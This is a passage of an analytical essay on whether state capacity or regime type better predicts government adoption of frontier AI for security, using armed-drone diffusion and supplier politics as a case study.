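# Do state capacity or political values better predict which governments adopt frontier AI for security?

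## What would it mean for state capacity or political values to predict adoption?

Governments adopt new security technology at very different speeds. Some armed forces, police forces and intelligence services buy a new tool within a year or two after it appears and build their work around it. Others buy it late, or buy it and don't use it. One broad explanation is state capacity, meaning a state's ability to carry out its decisions through revenue, skilled staff and working administration. The other is political values, meaning a government's commitments on liberty, dissent, privacy and the use of force. If capacity matters most, a well-run autocracy and a well-run democracy should adopt at about the same time, and a badly run state of either kind should lag. If values matter most, states with similar politics should adopt at about the same time, whatever the quality of their civil service.

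*Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) describes armed forces around the world experimenting with AI, and in some cases deploying it, while diplomats make slow progress on rules. Frontier AI is too new to have a long adoption record, so armed drones, AI surveillance, commercial spyware and military cyber forces serve as test cases. Testing either explanation on these cases requires some agreement about what counts as adoption, how to measure a state's capacity and its politics, and what "predict" means.

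### Frontier AI and the stages of adoption

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and the agents built on them. A general-purpose model can summarise a report, translate an intercepted message and write software, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as spotting vehicles in drone video. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Because newer models are more capable, an agency that bought a leading model three years ago and never replaced it probably no longer has frontier AI. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, and anyone with enough computing power can run these open-weight models without the developer's permission.

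A security agency is a state's armed force, police force, border service, or intelligence or cyber agency. Most states have several, and they may adopt frontier AI at different rates. For example, an army may be years behind the same country's signals-intelligence service.

An agency adopts a technology when it acquires it for its own work, and adoption comes in stages. The agency has access to a model when a supplier is willing and legally able to provide it, or when the agency can download an open-weight model and has the computers to run it. It purchases a model by signing a contract or taking out a licence. Use becomes routine when staff rely on the model for ordinary work, outside trials and demonstrations. The model is integrated when the agency has rewritten its procedures, retrained its staff and connected the model to its own data and command systems, so that removing the model would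 stop the work. Depth of use is how far an adopted technology has entered an agency's routine operations.

Military history gives good reason to keep these stages apart. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that every country in mid-19th-century Europe gained access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time. Prussia was the first to integrate them into a way of moving armies quickly. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used its aircraft mostly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. A dataset that recorded only which countries owned a carrier, or which bought one first,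 would miss most of these differences.

### Measuring state capacity

Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, define state capacity as the ability to perform the core functions of a modern state: protecting it from external threats, keeping internal order, running basic economic infrastructure, and raising revenue. They deliberately exclude what a government chooses to do with these abilities, so a state that could run a large welfare system but prefers not to has no less capacity. That separation is essential here because a measure of capacity that included policy choices would partly measure political values.

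The simplest measure of state capacity is tax revenue as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). To tax people, a government has to find them, keep records on them, employ collectors it can trust and punish evasion. A government that can do all this can probably do much else. But a capable state may choose to keep taxes low, so Hanson and Sigman call total revenue a noisy indicator. They also look at the kind of tax, because income tax requires record-keeping and a competent bureaucracy, while duties on trade are much easier to collect.

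The World Bank's government effectiveness score is based on opinion. It is one of six Worldwide Governance Indicators, which together combine 35 sources, including household surveys, company surveys and expert assessments, for more than 200 economies. In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) say the score covers perceptions of public services, the civil service, how policy is made and carried out, and the credibility of a government's decisions. They acknowledge that ideology, expectations and recent events can influence these perceptions. In December 2025 the Bank revised the method and recalculated every year back to 1996, so scores in older studies may not match the current ones.

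Hanson and Sigman's own index is the most elaborate of the three. They gathered 21 indicators for 1960 to 2015, covering a state's ability to raise money, to coerce and to administer. The list runs from the frequency of censuses to the share of territory under central control. They then assumed that a hidden quantity, capacity, lies behind all of them. In the version they settled on, each indicator *x* for a country in a given year follows the equation

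*x* = *c* + *λy* + *ε*

where *y* is the country's unobserved capacity that year, *λ* is how strongly the indicator responds to capacity, *c* is a constant and *ε* is error. A statistical procedure searches for the values of *y* that best account for all the indicators at once. Because the method tolerates gaps, it can score a country in years when half the indicators are missing.

They also fitted the model with two or three hidden quantities, in case taxing, coercing and administering were separate abilities. Only the single-quantity version gave stable results. States good at one tend to be good at the others, so the index is a sensible general measure, but nobody can use it to find out whether, say, administrative skill matters more for adoption than coercive power.

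The index passes some concrete checks. Economists had earlier posted ten letters to non-existent addresses in each of 159 countries and counted how many came back. Comparing countries at the same income level, Hanson and Sigman found that one extra point of capacity, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with about 21 percentage points more letters returned and a wait about 69 days shorter. The index also does not simply measure democracy, since Singapore, which is not a liberal democracy, ranks among the top 25 states for 2015.

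Researchers often use GDP or military spending as a proxy for state capacity because the figures are easy to find, but these measure size. A populous country can have a large economy and army despite a weak administration, and a small state can be very well run. Dividing by population only partly solves this problem. Hanson and Sigman report the correlation coefficients between their state capacity index and various other measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship.

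| Measure | Correlation with the Hanson and Sigman index |
|---|---|
| World Bank government effectiveness | 0.91 |
| GDP per head (log) | 0.79 |
| Military spending per head (log) | 0.70 |
| Tax revenue as a share of GDP | 0.66 |
| Military personnel per 1,000 people (log) | 0.26 |
| Police officers per 1,000 people (log) | 0.03 |

As the bottom two rows show, the number of soldiers a state has relative to its population is only weakly related to its capacity, and the number of police is almost unrelated to it. One explanation Hanson and Sigman offer is that rulers of weak or war-torn states expand their forces because they are weak. Governments also spend more on their militaries when they feel threatened, so a study that uses the defence budget to measure capacity will confuse capacity with threat. Budget size still matters in its own right, because an agency needs money to buy anything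 and a big budget can absorb an expensive failure.

The Hanson and Sigman capacity series is old. The version that Our World in Data (2026) carried in July 2026 ended in 2015, before any agency could have bought a modern general-purpose model. Capacity usually changes slowly, so a 2015 score is a fair guide to most countries today, but Venezuela, Libya and Syria all fell a long way between 1975 and 2015, and other countries may have moved since. The capacity measures also overlap with measures of politics. Three of Hanson and Sigman's 21 indicators come from V-Dem, which also supplies the most widely used regime classification, and Jiang and colleagues warn that their own six indicators correlate partly because they reuse the same sources. Some of the apparent link between good administration and democracy may come from the same experts answering both sets of questions.

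### Measuring regime type, and what it misses

Nobody has a good worldwide measure of governments' values, so researchers use regime type (where a state falls between full democracy and full autocracy) and hope it reflects those values.

V-Dem, short for Varieties of Democracy, is a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. A classification based on its data divides countries into four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but with too little fairness or freedom of expression and association for a real contest. An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and it protects civil liberties and equality before the law. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman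 and colleagues, 2026) counts 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies at the end of 2025. Countries close to a boundary could belong on either side of it, and the report puts the plausible number of democracies between 74 and 95.

Polity, an older series from the Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project*, scores states from −10 (hereditary monarchy) to +10 (consolidated democracy), based on how leaders reach office, what limits their authority and how open political competition is. Its data start in 1800, which suits studies of older technologies, but the published data stop at 2018 and its funder withdrew in early 2020. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) scores each country out of 100, with up to four points on each of 25 indicators, and classifies it as Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

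The three indices sometimes disagree, including on countries that matter a great deal for military technology. V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy, while Freedom House gives it 62 points and rates it Partly Free. Freedom House gave the United States 81 points for 2025 and still rates it Free, but Nord and colleagues moved it out of the liberal democracies for the first time in over 50 years. The Center for Systemic Peace had already cut the American Polity score to +8 in 2016, and its separate list of coups records a successful one in the United States on 20 January 2025, the day of the presidential inauguration. Few other index makers would code it that way. Some researchers average indices instead. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, a country-by-country index, averages scores from Freedom House, V-Dem and the Economist Intelligence Unit, then uses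 fixed cutoffs to sort countries into four classes with V-Dem's labels. A country near a cutoff can therefore count as a democracy in one study and an autocracy in another, even if the way it governs hasn't changed.

Regime type would be an imperfect guide to a government's values even if it were measured perfectly. The classes are broad enough that V-Dem puts Ukraine, Russia, India and Singapore together as electoral autocracies. The indices also measure institutions and freedoms, not what a government thinks about autonomous weapons. Freedom House says it assesses the rights people actually enjoy rather than governments as such, so its scores can also reflect rights taken away by rebels and armed groups.

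A February 2026 summit in Spain on responsible military AI shows how loose the link can be between a country's regime type and its stance on military AI. The summit's non-binding text made fairly modest promises, such as using AI in ways that comply with the law of war. Horowitz and Kahn report that 35 countries endorsed it, down from about 60 at each of the two earlier summits, and that neither the United States nor China did. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists Israel and Russia among the others that refused. V-Dem classifies two of these four countries as electoral democracies, one as an electoral autocracy and one as a closed autocracy.

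Values can also change with an election. *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a rapid shift in the American position on defence AI, from regulation at home and leadership in multilateral talks under Biden to a more isolationist approach under Trump. Freedom House took three points off the American score in 2025 and V-Dem lowered the country by a class, but both did so for reasons such as the weakening of Congress and of free expression, so a regime index would reflect the change in military AI policy only by coincidence.

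So if regime type turns out to predict adoption poorly, that will count against regime type. It will count less heavily against values.

### Why capacity might decide who adopts

The best-developed argument on the capacity side is Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, an American air force journal, the theory rests on two requirements for adopting an innovation, financial intensity and organisational capital. Financial intensity is mostly the cost of each unit of hardware, which is lower when firms already sell something similar to civilians. Organisational capital is the ability to change how an organisation works. Adoption requires a lot of it when a military service must redefine its purpose or lower the status of the people who run it.

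These requirements determine who adopts a tool and how fast. A cheap tool that fits existing routines spreads to almost everyone. An expensive tool that fits them reaches rich states first, and those states stay ahead. A cheap tool that disrupts routines favours young or flexible organisations and can let them overtake established powers. Very few ever master one that is both expensive and disruptive, like carrier warfare.

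This theory suggests that purchases of frontier AI will spread quickly and widely, but that the organisational demands of using it will depend on the job. Training a leading model costs an enormous amount, but the developer pays for that, and a security agency pays only to use the model. The technology is also commercial and general-purpose, which in Horowitz's account speeds diffusion, and he notes that a trained algorithm needs far less computing power to run than it took to create. Project Maven, an American programme that used image recognition to sort through drone footage, threatened nobody's career, and Horowitz classes it as easy to adopt. He contrasts it with the X-47B, a drone that could land itself on an aircraft carrier, which he says the US military failed to fund because of bureaucratic resistance. Using a model to summarise documents should be similarly easy for an agency to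 adopt, whereas using AI to help run battles requires new specialists, new promotion paths and commanders willing to rely on it.

The theory therefore implies that capacity should matter more at the later stages than at the early ones, because almost any ministry can sign a contract, but far fewer can reorganise an intelligence service around what they bought.

The theory concerns the organisational capital of a particular army or agency, though, while the indices measure the capacity of the whole state. Interwar Britain had one of the most effective governments in the world, but its navy misjudged the aircraft carrier. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, similarly attributes the present-day United States' lag in military AI to institutions rather than technology. Horowitz expects open-minded militaries to be younger, to spend more on research and to define their task broadly,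 but government effectiveness scores measure none of these traits.

Organisational capital is also hard to measure without circularity, because the most obvious evidence that an organisation can change is that it has changed. Horowitz acknowledges this problem. When he applied the theory to terrorist groups and suicide bombing, he used a group's age as a proxy for its rigidity, and critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, replied that size would be a better one. Because the choice of proxy is disputed, a failed test might reflect a poor proxy rather than a flaw in the theory.

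### Why values might decide instead

On the values side there are several arguments, and they pull in different directions.

Autocrats have a reason to want tools of repression. A ruler who cannot lose an election can still lose power to a popular uprising or a conspiracy, and surveillance makes both easier to detect. Automation also makes rulers less dependent on police officers and conscripts, who may sympathise with protesters and refuse to act against their neighbours. Horowitz argues that handing some military decisions to algorithms appeals to autocracies for a similar reason, because they do not trust their own people. However, a powerful surveillance system also empowers whoever runs it, and rulers who fear coups may not want their security chiefs to have one.

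Repression also appeals to some governments that are not autocracies. Nord and colleagues find that between 2015 and 2025 government censorship of the media worsened substantially in 44 countries and repression of civil society groups in 39. A government that is becoming more repressive may want new tools more than a stable dictatorship that has had informers in place for decades. If so, the direction in which a regime is changing could matter as much as its type.

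Democracies have a different motive for adopting AI, because voters punish leaders for dead soldiers and elected governments should therefore value machines that keep soldiers out of danger. Horowitz expects AI to appeal to them for this reason, even more than remotely piloted aircraft did. But there is a rival explanation in the same passage. Countries such as Australia, Canada and many European states are rich, have expensive labour and struggle to recruit, so replacing people with equipment makes sense for them whatever their voters feel about casualties. Most of those countries are also democracies, so a finding that democracies buy more uncrewed systems would fit either explanation.

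Democracies, however, face more restraint than autocracies. Courts can strike a programme down, legislatures can refuse to pay for it, journalists can expose it and voters can object. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which told federal agencies to test models rigorously and assess risks, is a mild example. The argument applies most strongly to liberal democracies, which V-Dem defines as having strong judicial and legislative checks, so adoption should differ between liberal and electoral democracies as well as between democracies and autocracies. It should also apply more to domestic policing than to foreign espionage, whose targets cannot vote or easily sue. Restraint may not always slow adoption. Horowitz notes that commanders' trust in a technology depends partly on whether it behaves predictably, so agencies required to test their systems may come to trust them enough to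 use them.

If governments adopt AI for repression, autocracies should adopt more. If they adopt it to avoid casualties, democracies should adopt more, but if democratic values restrain its use, democracies should adopt less. When two of these effects operate at once, they can cancel, so a study that combines all agencies may find no difference between regimes even where values matter a lot. Horowitz concludes that "incentives exist for nearly all types of political regimes" to develop military AI. Studying one technology and one kind of agency at a time tests the values explanation more fairly.

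### Threat and suppliers

Two other factors could produce the same patterns without much help from capacity or values.

Security threat is the more obvious factor. A state that expects to be attacked will buy what it thinks it needs. South Korea developed the SGR-A1, a semi-autonomous gun system, to guard its border with the North. Ruzic treats wartime Ukraine separately from the other approaches to buying military AI he compares, because the war has shaped how Ukraine adopts it. Threat can also spread technology by leading states to copy their rivals. Scholars once expected this copying to be quick and general, but later work found it much more uneven. Some armies even copy the outward form of stronger ones when it does not suit them, as the historian Theo Farrell found of the Irish army after independence.

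The other is supplier control, the power of producing states and firms to decide who may obtain a technology and on what terms. A government may have the money, staff and desire to adopt a technology but find that nobody will sell it to them. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that if the computing needed for advanced AI stayed beyond the reach of companies in most countries, advanced AI would spread only through trade or agreements between states, or by theft. Open-weight models reduce suppliers' control, though governments still need computers to run them.

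Supplier control can easily be mistaken for an effect of the adopting government's values. Suppose democratic and autocratic governments want a technology equally, but its only producers will sell it only to democracies. The data will show democracies adopting it far more, but the gap will be due to the sellers' values rather than the buyers'.

### Raw rates, conditional associations and causes

Saying that a factor predicts adoption can mean several things. The simplest is that groups of states that differ on the factor have different raw adoption rates. A raw rate is the share of a group that has adopted, without adjusting for other differences between groups. It can also mean that the factor is linked to adoption among states that are alike in the other measured respects, which is called a conditional association. The raw difference and the conditional association can point in opposite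 directions, as an invented example with 100 states shows.

| | Democracies | Autocracies | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High capacity | 28 of 40 adopt (70%) | 8 of 10 adopt (80%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Low capacity | 2 of 10 adopt (20%) | 12 of 40 adopt (30%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| All | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

In the bottom row, democracies lead by 20 percentage points, but autocracies lead by 10 points among both high-capacity and low-capacity states. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because four-fifths of the democracies have high capacity and four-fifths of the autocracies have low capacity. The democracies' overall rate therefore mostly reflects their high-capacity rate (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60), while the autocracies' mostly reflects their low-capacity rate (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40). If half the states of each regime type had high capacity and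 half had low capacity, and the rates inside the table stayed the same, autocracies would lead by 55% to 45%.

Among high-capacity governments, 72% adopt frontier AI for security, compared with 28% of low-capacity ones, a gap of 44 points. Within each regime type, the gap is 50 points, so adjusting for regime type makes capacity look slightly more important.

The same table can be used to forecast which states adopt. Guessing "yes" for every high-capacity state and "no" for the rest gets 72 of the 100 right. Guessing by regime type gets 60, against 50 for a coin toss. Using both still gets 72, because more than half of the states in every high-capacity group adopt and fewer than half in every low-capacity group do, so regime type never changes the guess. Adding regime type would make probability forecasts only slightly more accurate. A factor can therefore have a real conditional association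 with adoption and still be nearly useless for forecasting.

The 10-point lead for autocracies also depends on very few cases. The example has only ten high-capacity autocracies, and if one of the eight adopters had not adopted, their rate would be 70%, the same as the high-capacity democracies'. Likewise, one more adopter among the ten low-capacity democracies would close the gap between low-capacity states. Real data have this problem too, since capable autocracies and weak democracies are the less common combinations, and they are the cases that help separate the effect of capacity from that of regime type.

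A conditional association does not establish causation. The example compares states with the same capacity, but the autocracies in each group might face more threats or have friendlier suppliers, and either could account for their lead. Adjusting for capacity can also hide part of democracy's effect. If democracy tends to build better administration over time, and better administration leads to adoption, then part of democracy's effect runs through capacity. Causation might also run in the other direction. A government that buys surveillance tools and uses them on its critics will lose points on an index of freedom, and it will then look as if repression led to the purchase, even though the purchase came first.

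An association that is likely to last is enough to forecast which governments will have frontier AI in four years, but judging whether training civil servants or passing a privacy law would change the outcome requires evidence of a cause. Following the same states through time provides better evidence of this than comparing different states, because many of the differences between countries stay fixed. Nord and colleagues count 62 countries that were becoming more or less democratic in 2025, so regimes offer plenty of change to study. Capacity mostly changes too slowly for the same approach to work well, so its causal role may be harder to establish even where it predicts adoption better.

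## What does the spread of armed drones show?

Armed drones have been spreading for 25 years, and the factors that predict which governments adopt them have changed from decade to decade. Regime type predicted little at first, became a strong predictor in the 2010s and has probably weakened since. Changes in who was selling drones explain much of this.

This section covers medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which are reusable aircraft that a crew flies remotely. They can stay up for hours and fire missiles. The best known are the American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. *States operating armed MALE drones*, a list the campaign group Drone Wars UK updated in November 2026, has entries for 54 countries.

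Far more countries have unarmed military drones than armed ones. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020) counted 95 countries with military drones in active service and could confirm that 12 of them operated armed drones. Another 22 were acquiring or developing armed drones, or had operated them in the past. A study of all military drones is therefore mostly a study of unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, and its results may not hold for armed drones.

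### Threat, technology and politics

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, built the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones to find out whether governments adopt a technology because they have an interest in it or because they are able to get it. They found evidence for both. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated ones.

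Technological capacity and state capacity usually go together, but a country can have good engineers and a corrupt tax office. So the finding supports the state capacity explanation only indirectly, and only for more advanced drones.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz also found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes, and they suggest that each had its own reasons. Democracies want to keep their soldiers out of danger. In *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, an article from the Stanford research centre CISAC, Fuhrmann argues that drones give autocrats who distrust their armies more centralised control over the use of force.

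Comparing democracies with all other regimes can hide a pattern like this. Suppose that 10% of democracies, 15% of autocracies and 5% of mixed regimes start armed programmes. If there are as many autocracies as mixed regimes, the rate for all non-democracies is also 10%, and regime type seems not to matter.

### China enters the market

Five years later, the same two researchers and Joshua Schwartz studied armed drones alone, using data on countries from 1994 to 2019 (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann 2022, *Who's prone to drone?*). Up to 2010, regime type had no significant effect on which countries pursued or obtained them. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both. The researchers attribute the change to China's arrival as an exporter, which made armed drones easier to get, particularly for non-democracies. They also found that states seeking status were more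 likely to pursue armed drones, whatever threats they faced.

The result for the early period is weaker evidence than it looks. Only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, all democracies, had armed drones before 2011, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), a Foreign Affairs essay by the same three researchers. With only three owners, a study has little chance of finding a significant effect of regime type on who obtains the technology, even if there is one.

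Eighteen countries obtained armed drones from 2011 to 2019, more than in the earlier period. Eleven of them bought from China, while the United States sold only to France. In a reprint of the essay in the magazine Majalla, Horowitz and colleagues add that nine of China's 11 customers were non-democracies when they first acquired the drones, and that non-democracies overall were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire them.

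The essay is unclear on whether "eight times" compares raw rates or adjusts for other differences, but it is probably an adjusted association from a statistical model. At least three of the 18 new owners were democracies (France and two of China's customers), so non-democracies outnumbered democracies among them by at most 15 to three, or five to one. For the raw rates to differ by a factor of eight, the world would have needed at least about 1.6 democracies for every non-democracy, and the two groups are closer to equal in size. The figure also depends on very few democratic buyers. If one of the 15 had been a democracy, the raw count would have been 14 to four, or 3.5 to one.

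### How a new seller can make regime type matter

American sales were rare partly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement whose members, now 35 countries, voluntarily apply common rules to exports. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* explains that the strictest rules cover any drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to start from "a strong presumption to deny" such sales. In 1987 drones were mostly one-way targets and short-range scouts, so it made some sense to treat them as missiles, but the same rules later applied to the Reaper.

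China never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, though it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines and says its export models fall just below the strictest category. It also asks less of its customers than the United States, whose 2015 export policy required buyers to obey international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, has said that one of China's selling points is that it does not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies".

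To see how such a seller can create a gap between regimes, think of adoption as the product of two shares:

share adopting = share that wants the drones × share of those that can find a willing and acceptable seller

In the invented example below, 20% of democracies and 20% of non-democracies want armed drones throughout. Only the sellers change.

| Sellers in the market | Democracies able to buy | Non-democracies able to buy | Democracies adopting | Non-democracies adopting |
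|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strict seller | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| A lenient seller that democracies avoid joins | 10% | 80% | 2% | 16% |
| A lenient seller that both groups accept joins | 80% | 90% | 16% | 18% |

At first, democracies and non-democracies both want armed drones but few of either can get them, so regime type does not predict which states adopt them. When the first lenient seller enters the market, non-democracies can buy the drones they already wanted. They become eight times as likely as democracies to adopt them, even though they want them no more than democracies do. Democracies nearly catch up when a second lenient seller arrives.

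The gap in the second row appears only because democracies avoid the new seller. Real democracies do seem to have avoided China. Drone Wars UK lists no NATO member with Chinese armed drones, and Serbia's purchase in 2020 was reportedly China's first export of military aircraft equipment to Europe. That reluctance is a political preference, though it has more to do with alliances than with liberty. American conditions may also deter some buyers more than others, since a government with no plans to attack its own citizens unlawfully loses nothing by promising not to. So the sellers' rules can explain much of the gap between democracies and autocracies in the 2010s, but this doesn't show that buyers' values were irrelevant.

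One seller's refusal can achieve little when the buyer has other suppliers, as the United Arab Emirates' drone purchases show. The UAE had bought Chinese armed drones by about 2015. In 2020 the Trump administration approved a sale of armed Reapers to the UAE, but the Biden administration paused it. By September 2022 Turkey had reportedly delivered 20 TB2 drones to the country.

### Turkey and the narrowing gap

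Turkey had overtaken China as the largest supplier of military drones by 2021, according to the *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. The dataset covers 633 transfers of armed and unarmed drones between 1995 and September 2023. From 2018, the United States, China and Turkey made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65% of these sales, China 26% and the United States 8%. CNAS attributes Turkey's lead to quick deliveries and to the good press its TB2 drone received from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

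Turkey has belonged to the missile regime since 1997, according to a United Nations list of its treaty commitments, so membership can't explain why it sells so freely. The regime is weak in any case, because no member can veto another's exports, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. The TB2 also carries far less than 500 kilograms. Drone Wars UK's March 2025 update, *Armed Drone Proliferation*, described Turkey as apparently willing to sell to "almost anyone".

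Unlike China, Turkey belongs to NATO, so democracies allied with the United States have less reason to avoid buying from it. If the supply explanation is right, the regime gap should have narrowed after 2020. Drone Wars UK says 24 countries have gained their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. Its country entries appear to list 25, perhaps because cases like Ethiopia, which acquired Chinese, Turkish and Iranian models at about the same time, are hard to assign to one supplier. Another eight countries seem to have got their first armed drones elsewhere or fitted weapons to drones they already had.

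The table groups these 33 newcomers by their type of government when they acquired armed drones. The groups roughly follow V-Dem's line between democracies and autocracies, and the middle row contains countries close to that line.

| | First armed by Turkey | First armed by others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | Croatia, Poland, Romania | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain | 8 |
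| Near the line | Albania, Kenya, Kosovo, Malaysia, Maldives, Niger | Indonesia | 7 |
| Non-democracies | Bangladesh, Burkina Faso, Chad, Djibouti, Ethiopia, Kuwait, Kyrgyzstan, Libya, Mali, Morocco, Rwanda, Somalia, Togo, Tunisia, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan | 18 |

If countries near the line between democracy and non-democracy count as democracies, non-democracies lead by 18 to 15. If they don't, the lead is 25 to 8, or about three to one. Both leads are smaller than the five to one for 2011 to 2019, but that ratio is an upper limit and comes from a different dataset. A country's regime can also change soon after it orders or receives drones. Tunisia was a democracy when it signed its contract in March 2020, but its president had suspended parliament by the time the drones arrived. Niger had an elected government when it received its drones, but soldiers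 overthrew that government a year later.

Turkish sales explain only part of the narrowing. Between three and nine of Turkey's 25 first-time customers were democracies (12% to 36%), compared with two of China's 11 (18%) in the 2010s. Five of the clearest democracies in the table are western European countries that used American or Israeli aircraft. But Poland, Romania, Croatia and Albania fit the supply explanation well, since they are NATO members that never bought from China and bought once an ally offered an affordable drone. Poland signed eight months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The other three bought after the invasion had given them another reason to buy, so the timing doesn't show whether they were responding to the new supplier or the new threat.

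The western European cases suggest that democratic politics independently slowed the adoption of armed drones. Germany agreed to acquire them in 2022, after a long public debate about their ethics and legality. Italy had American approval to arm its Reapers in 2015, but budget problems and political opposition delayed the project until 2023. The Dutch parliament voted for armed drones in April 2022, the government approved them in 2023, and the defence ministry confirmed in August 2026 that its Reapers now flew with weapons. Spain flew its Reapers unarmed for about four years before deciding to buy missiles for them. All four countries could obtain a suitable aircraft years before they armed one, but all eventually did.

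Wealth has become a poor predictor of which governments buy armed drones. Of the 33 newcomers, nine are high-income countries by the World Bank's classification and ten are low-income: Burkina Faso, Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Mali, Niger, Rwanda, Somalia, Sudan and Togo. Only about 25 countries are classified as low-income, so the poorest countries are over-represented. Most of the ten were fighting insurgents or a civil war, which again suggests that threat matters. CNAS found that transfers of military drones to Africa rose from about two a year before 2020 to nearly 13 a year afterwards.

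Price helps explain this. Croatia paid about $95 million for six Turkish TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or roughly $16 million per aircraft. Germany is paying €1.9 billion for eight American SeaGuardians, or nearly €240 million each. The contracts cover different things and the American drone is much more capable, but a poor government can afford the Turkish one. Some still struggle to pay. Angola signed for Turkish drones in March 2023, but financial difficulties were reportedly delaying delivery in October 2024.

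The United States has been loosening its own rules in response. In 2020 it decided to treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of the less restricted category, and the Biden administration kept the change. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, reports that the new policy could allow a sale of more than 100 MQ-9s to Saudi Arabia. An official said the aim was to make America the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". As sellers compete, a government's politics will probably matter even less to whether it can buy drones.

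### Owning drones and using them well

Counting the countries that own armed drones may miss most of what matters. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2016) argue in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* that a country must first design and build an advanced aircraft, which takes laboratories, test sites and experience that it can't easily borrow from other industries. It must then have the infrastructure to support the aircraft and an organisation that can use it. Gilli and Gilli examined reconnaissance drones, combat drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving onto a target. Even the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them.

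*Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), an essay for The Diplomat, compares counting drones without their supporting infrastructure to counting trains in the early 20th century without the railway network. Most countries lacked communications satellites and so could not fly drones much beyond 100 kilometres. Iraq's first drone strike hit its own soldiers. France spent about 15 years trying to develop a long-range surveillance drone and then bought the Reaper.

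They overestimated how hard it was to clear the first hurdle, which was building the aircraft. Their May 2016 essay cited Turkey as a country that had not managed to produce its own version of the 20-year-old Predator. But the Turkish army had received its first six TB2s that March and was using them against Kurdish militants by September. Buyers didn't have to clear this hurdle at all, because someone else had built the aircraft.

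The second hurdle has remained more of an obstacle. A US military report in 2019 suggested that only one of Iraq's Chinese drones still worked, after crashes and maintenance problems. Jordan was unhappy with its six Chinese drones and put them up for sale. When Niger's TB2s arrived in 2022, the base was unfinished and the pilots and image analysts were untrained. Drone Wars UK thinks Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan may have bought their drones for prestige, which fits the finding about status. If adoption is measured by purchases, all of these countries count as adopters, as does Belgium, whose crews control drones over the Mediterranean from a base at home.

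Adoption-capacity theory would predict this pattern, in which organisation matters more after the purchase than before it. But a supplier can also sell some of the organisation. Turkey trained Qatar's pilots for four months and promised two years of support. Azerbaijan ordered drones only months before using them in 2020, and contractors may have flown them. Drone Wars UK thinks contractors probably operate the drones at an airbase in eastern Libya. A government with a weak air force can come to use drones routinely this way, but continuing to do so then depends on its supplier.

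Weak states can also use drones often without using them well. Mali, Burkina Faso and Nigeria have repeatedly targeted insurgents in drone strikes and killed many civilians. A Nigerian strike in December 2023 killed at least 85 people at a religious festival. Such campaigns are possible partly because the insurgents have few weapons that can shoot down a drone.

Skill and supporting equipment matter more against a stronger opponent. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) concluded that drones remain vulnerable to air defences and electronic jamming, and that they need expensive supporting systems and highly trained people. They studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, which enthusiasts often cite as proof that drones help the weak. Ukraine's experience is consistent with this conclusion. Its TB2s hit advancing Russian columns in the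 first months of the 2022 invasion but had almost disappeared from view by August. These selected cases give good reason to think that capacity affects how well armed forces use drones, but they can't show how strongly, or whether capacity would still predict skilled use after accounting for combat experience and help from suppliers.

### Cheap one-way attack drones

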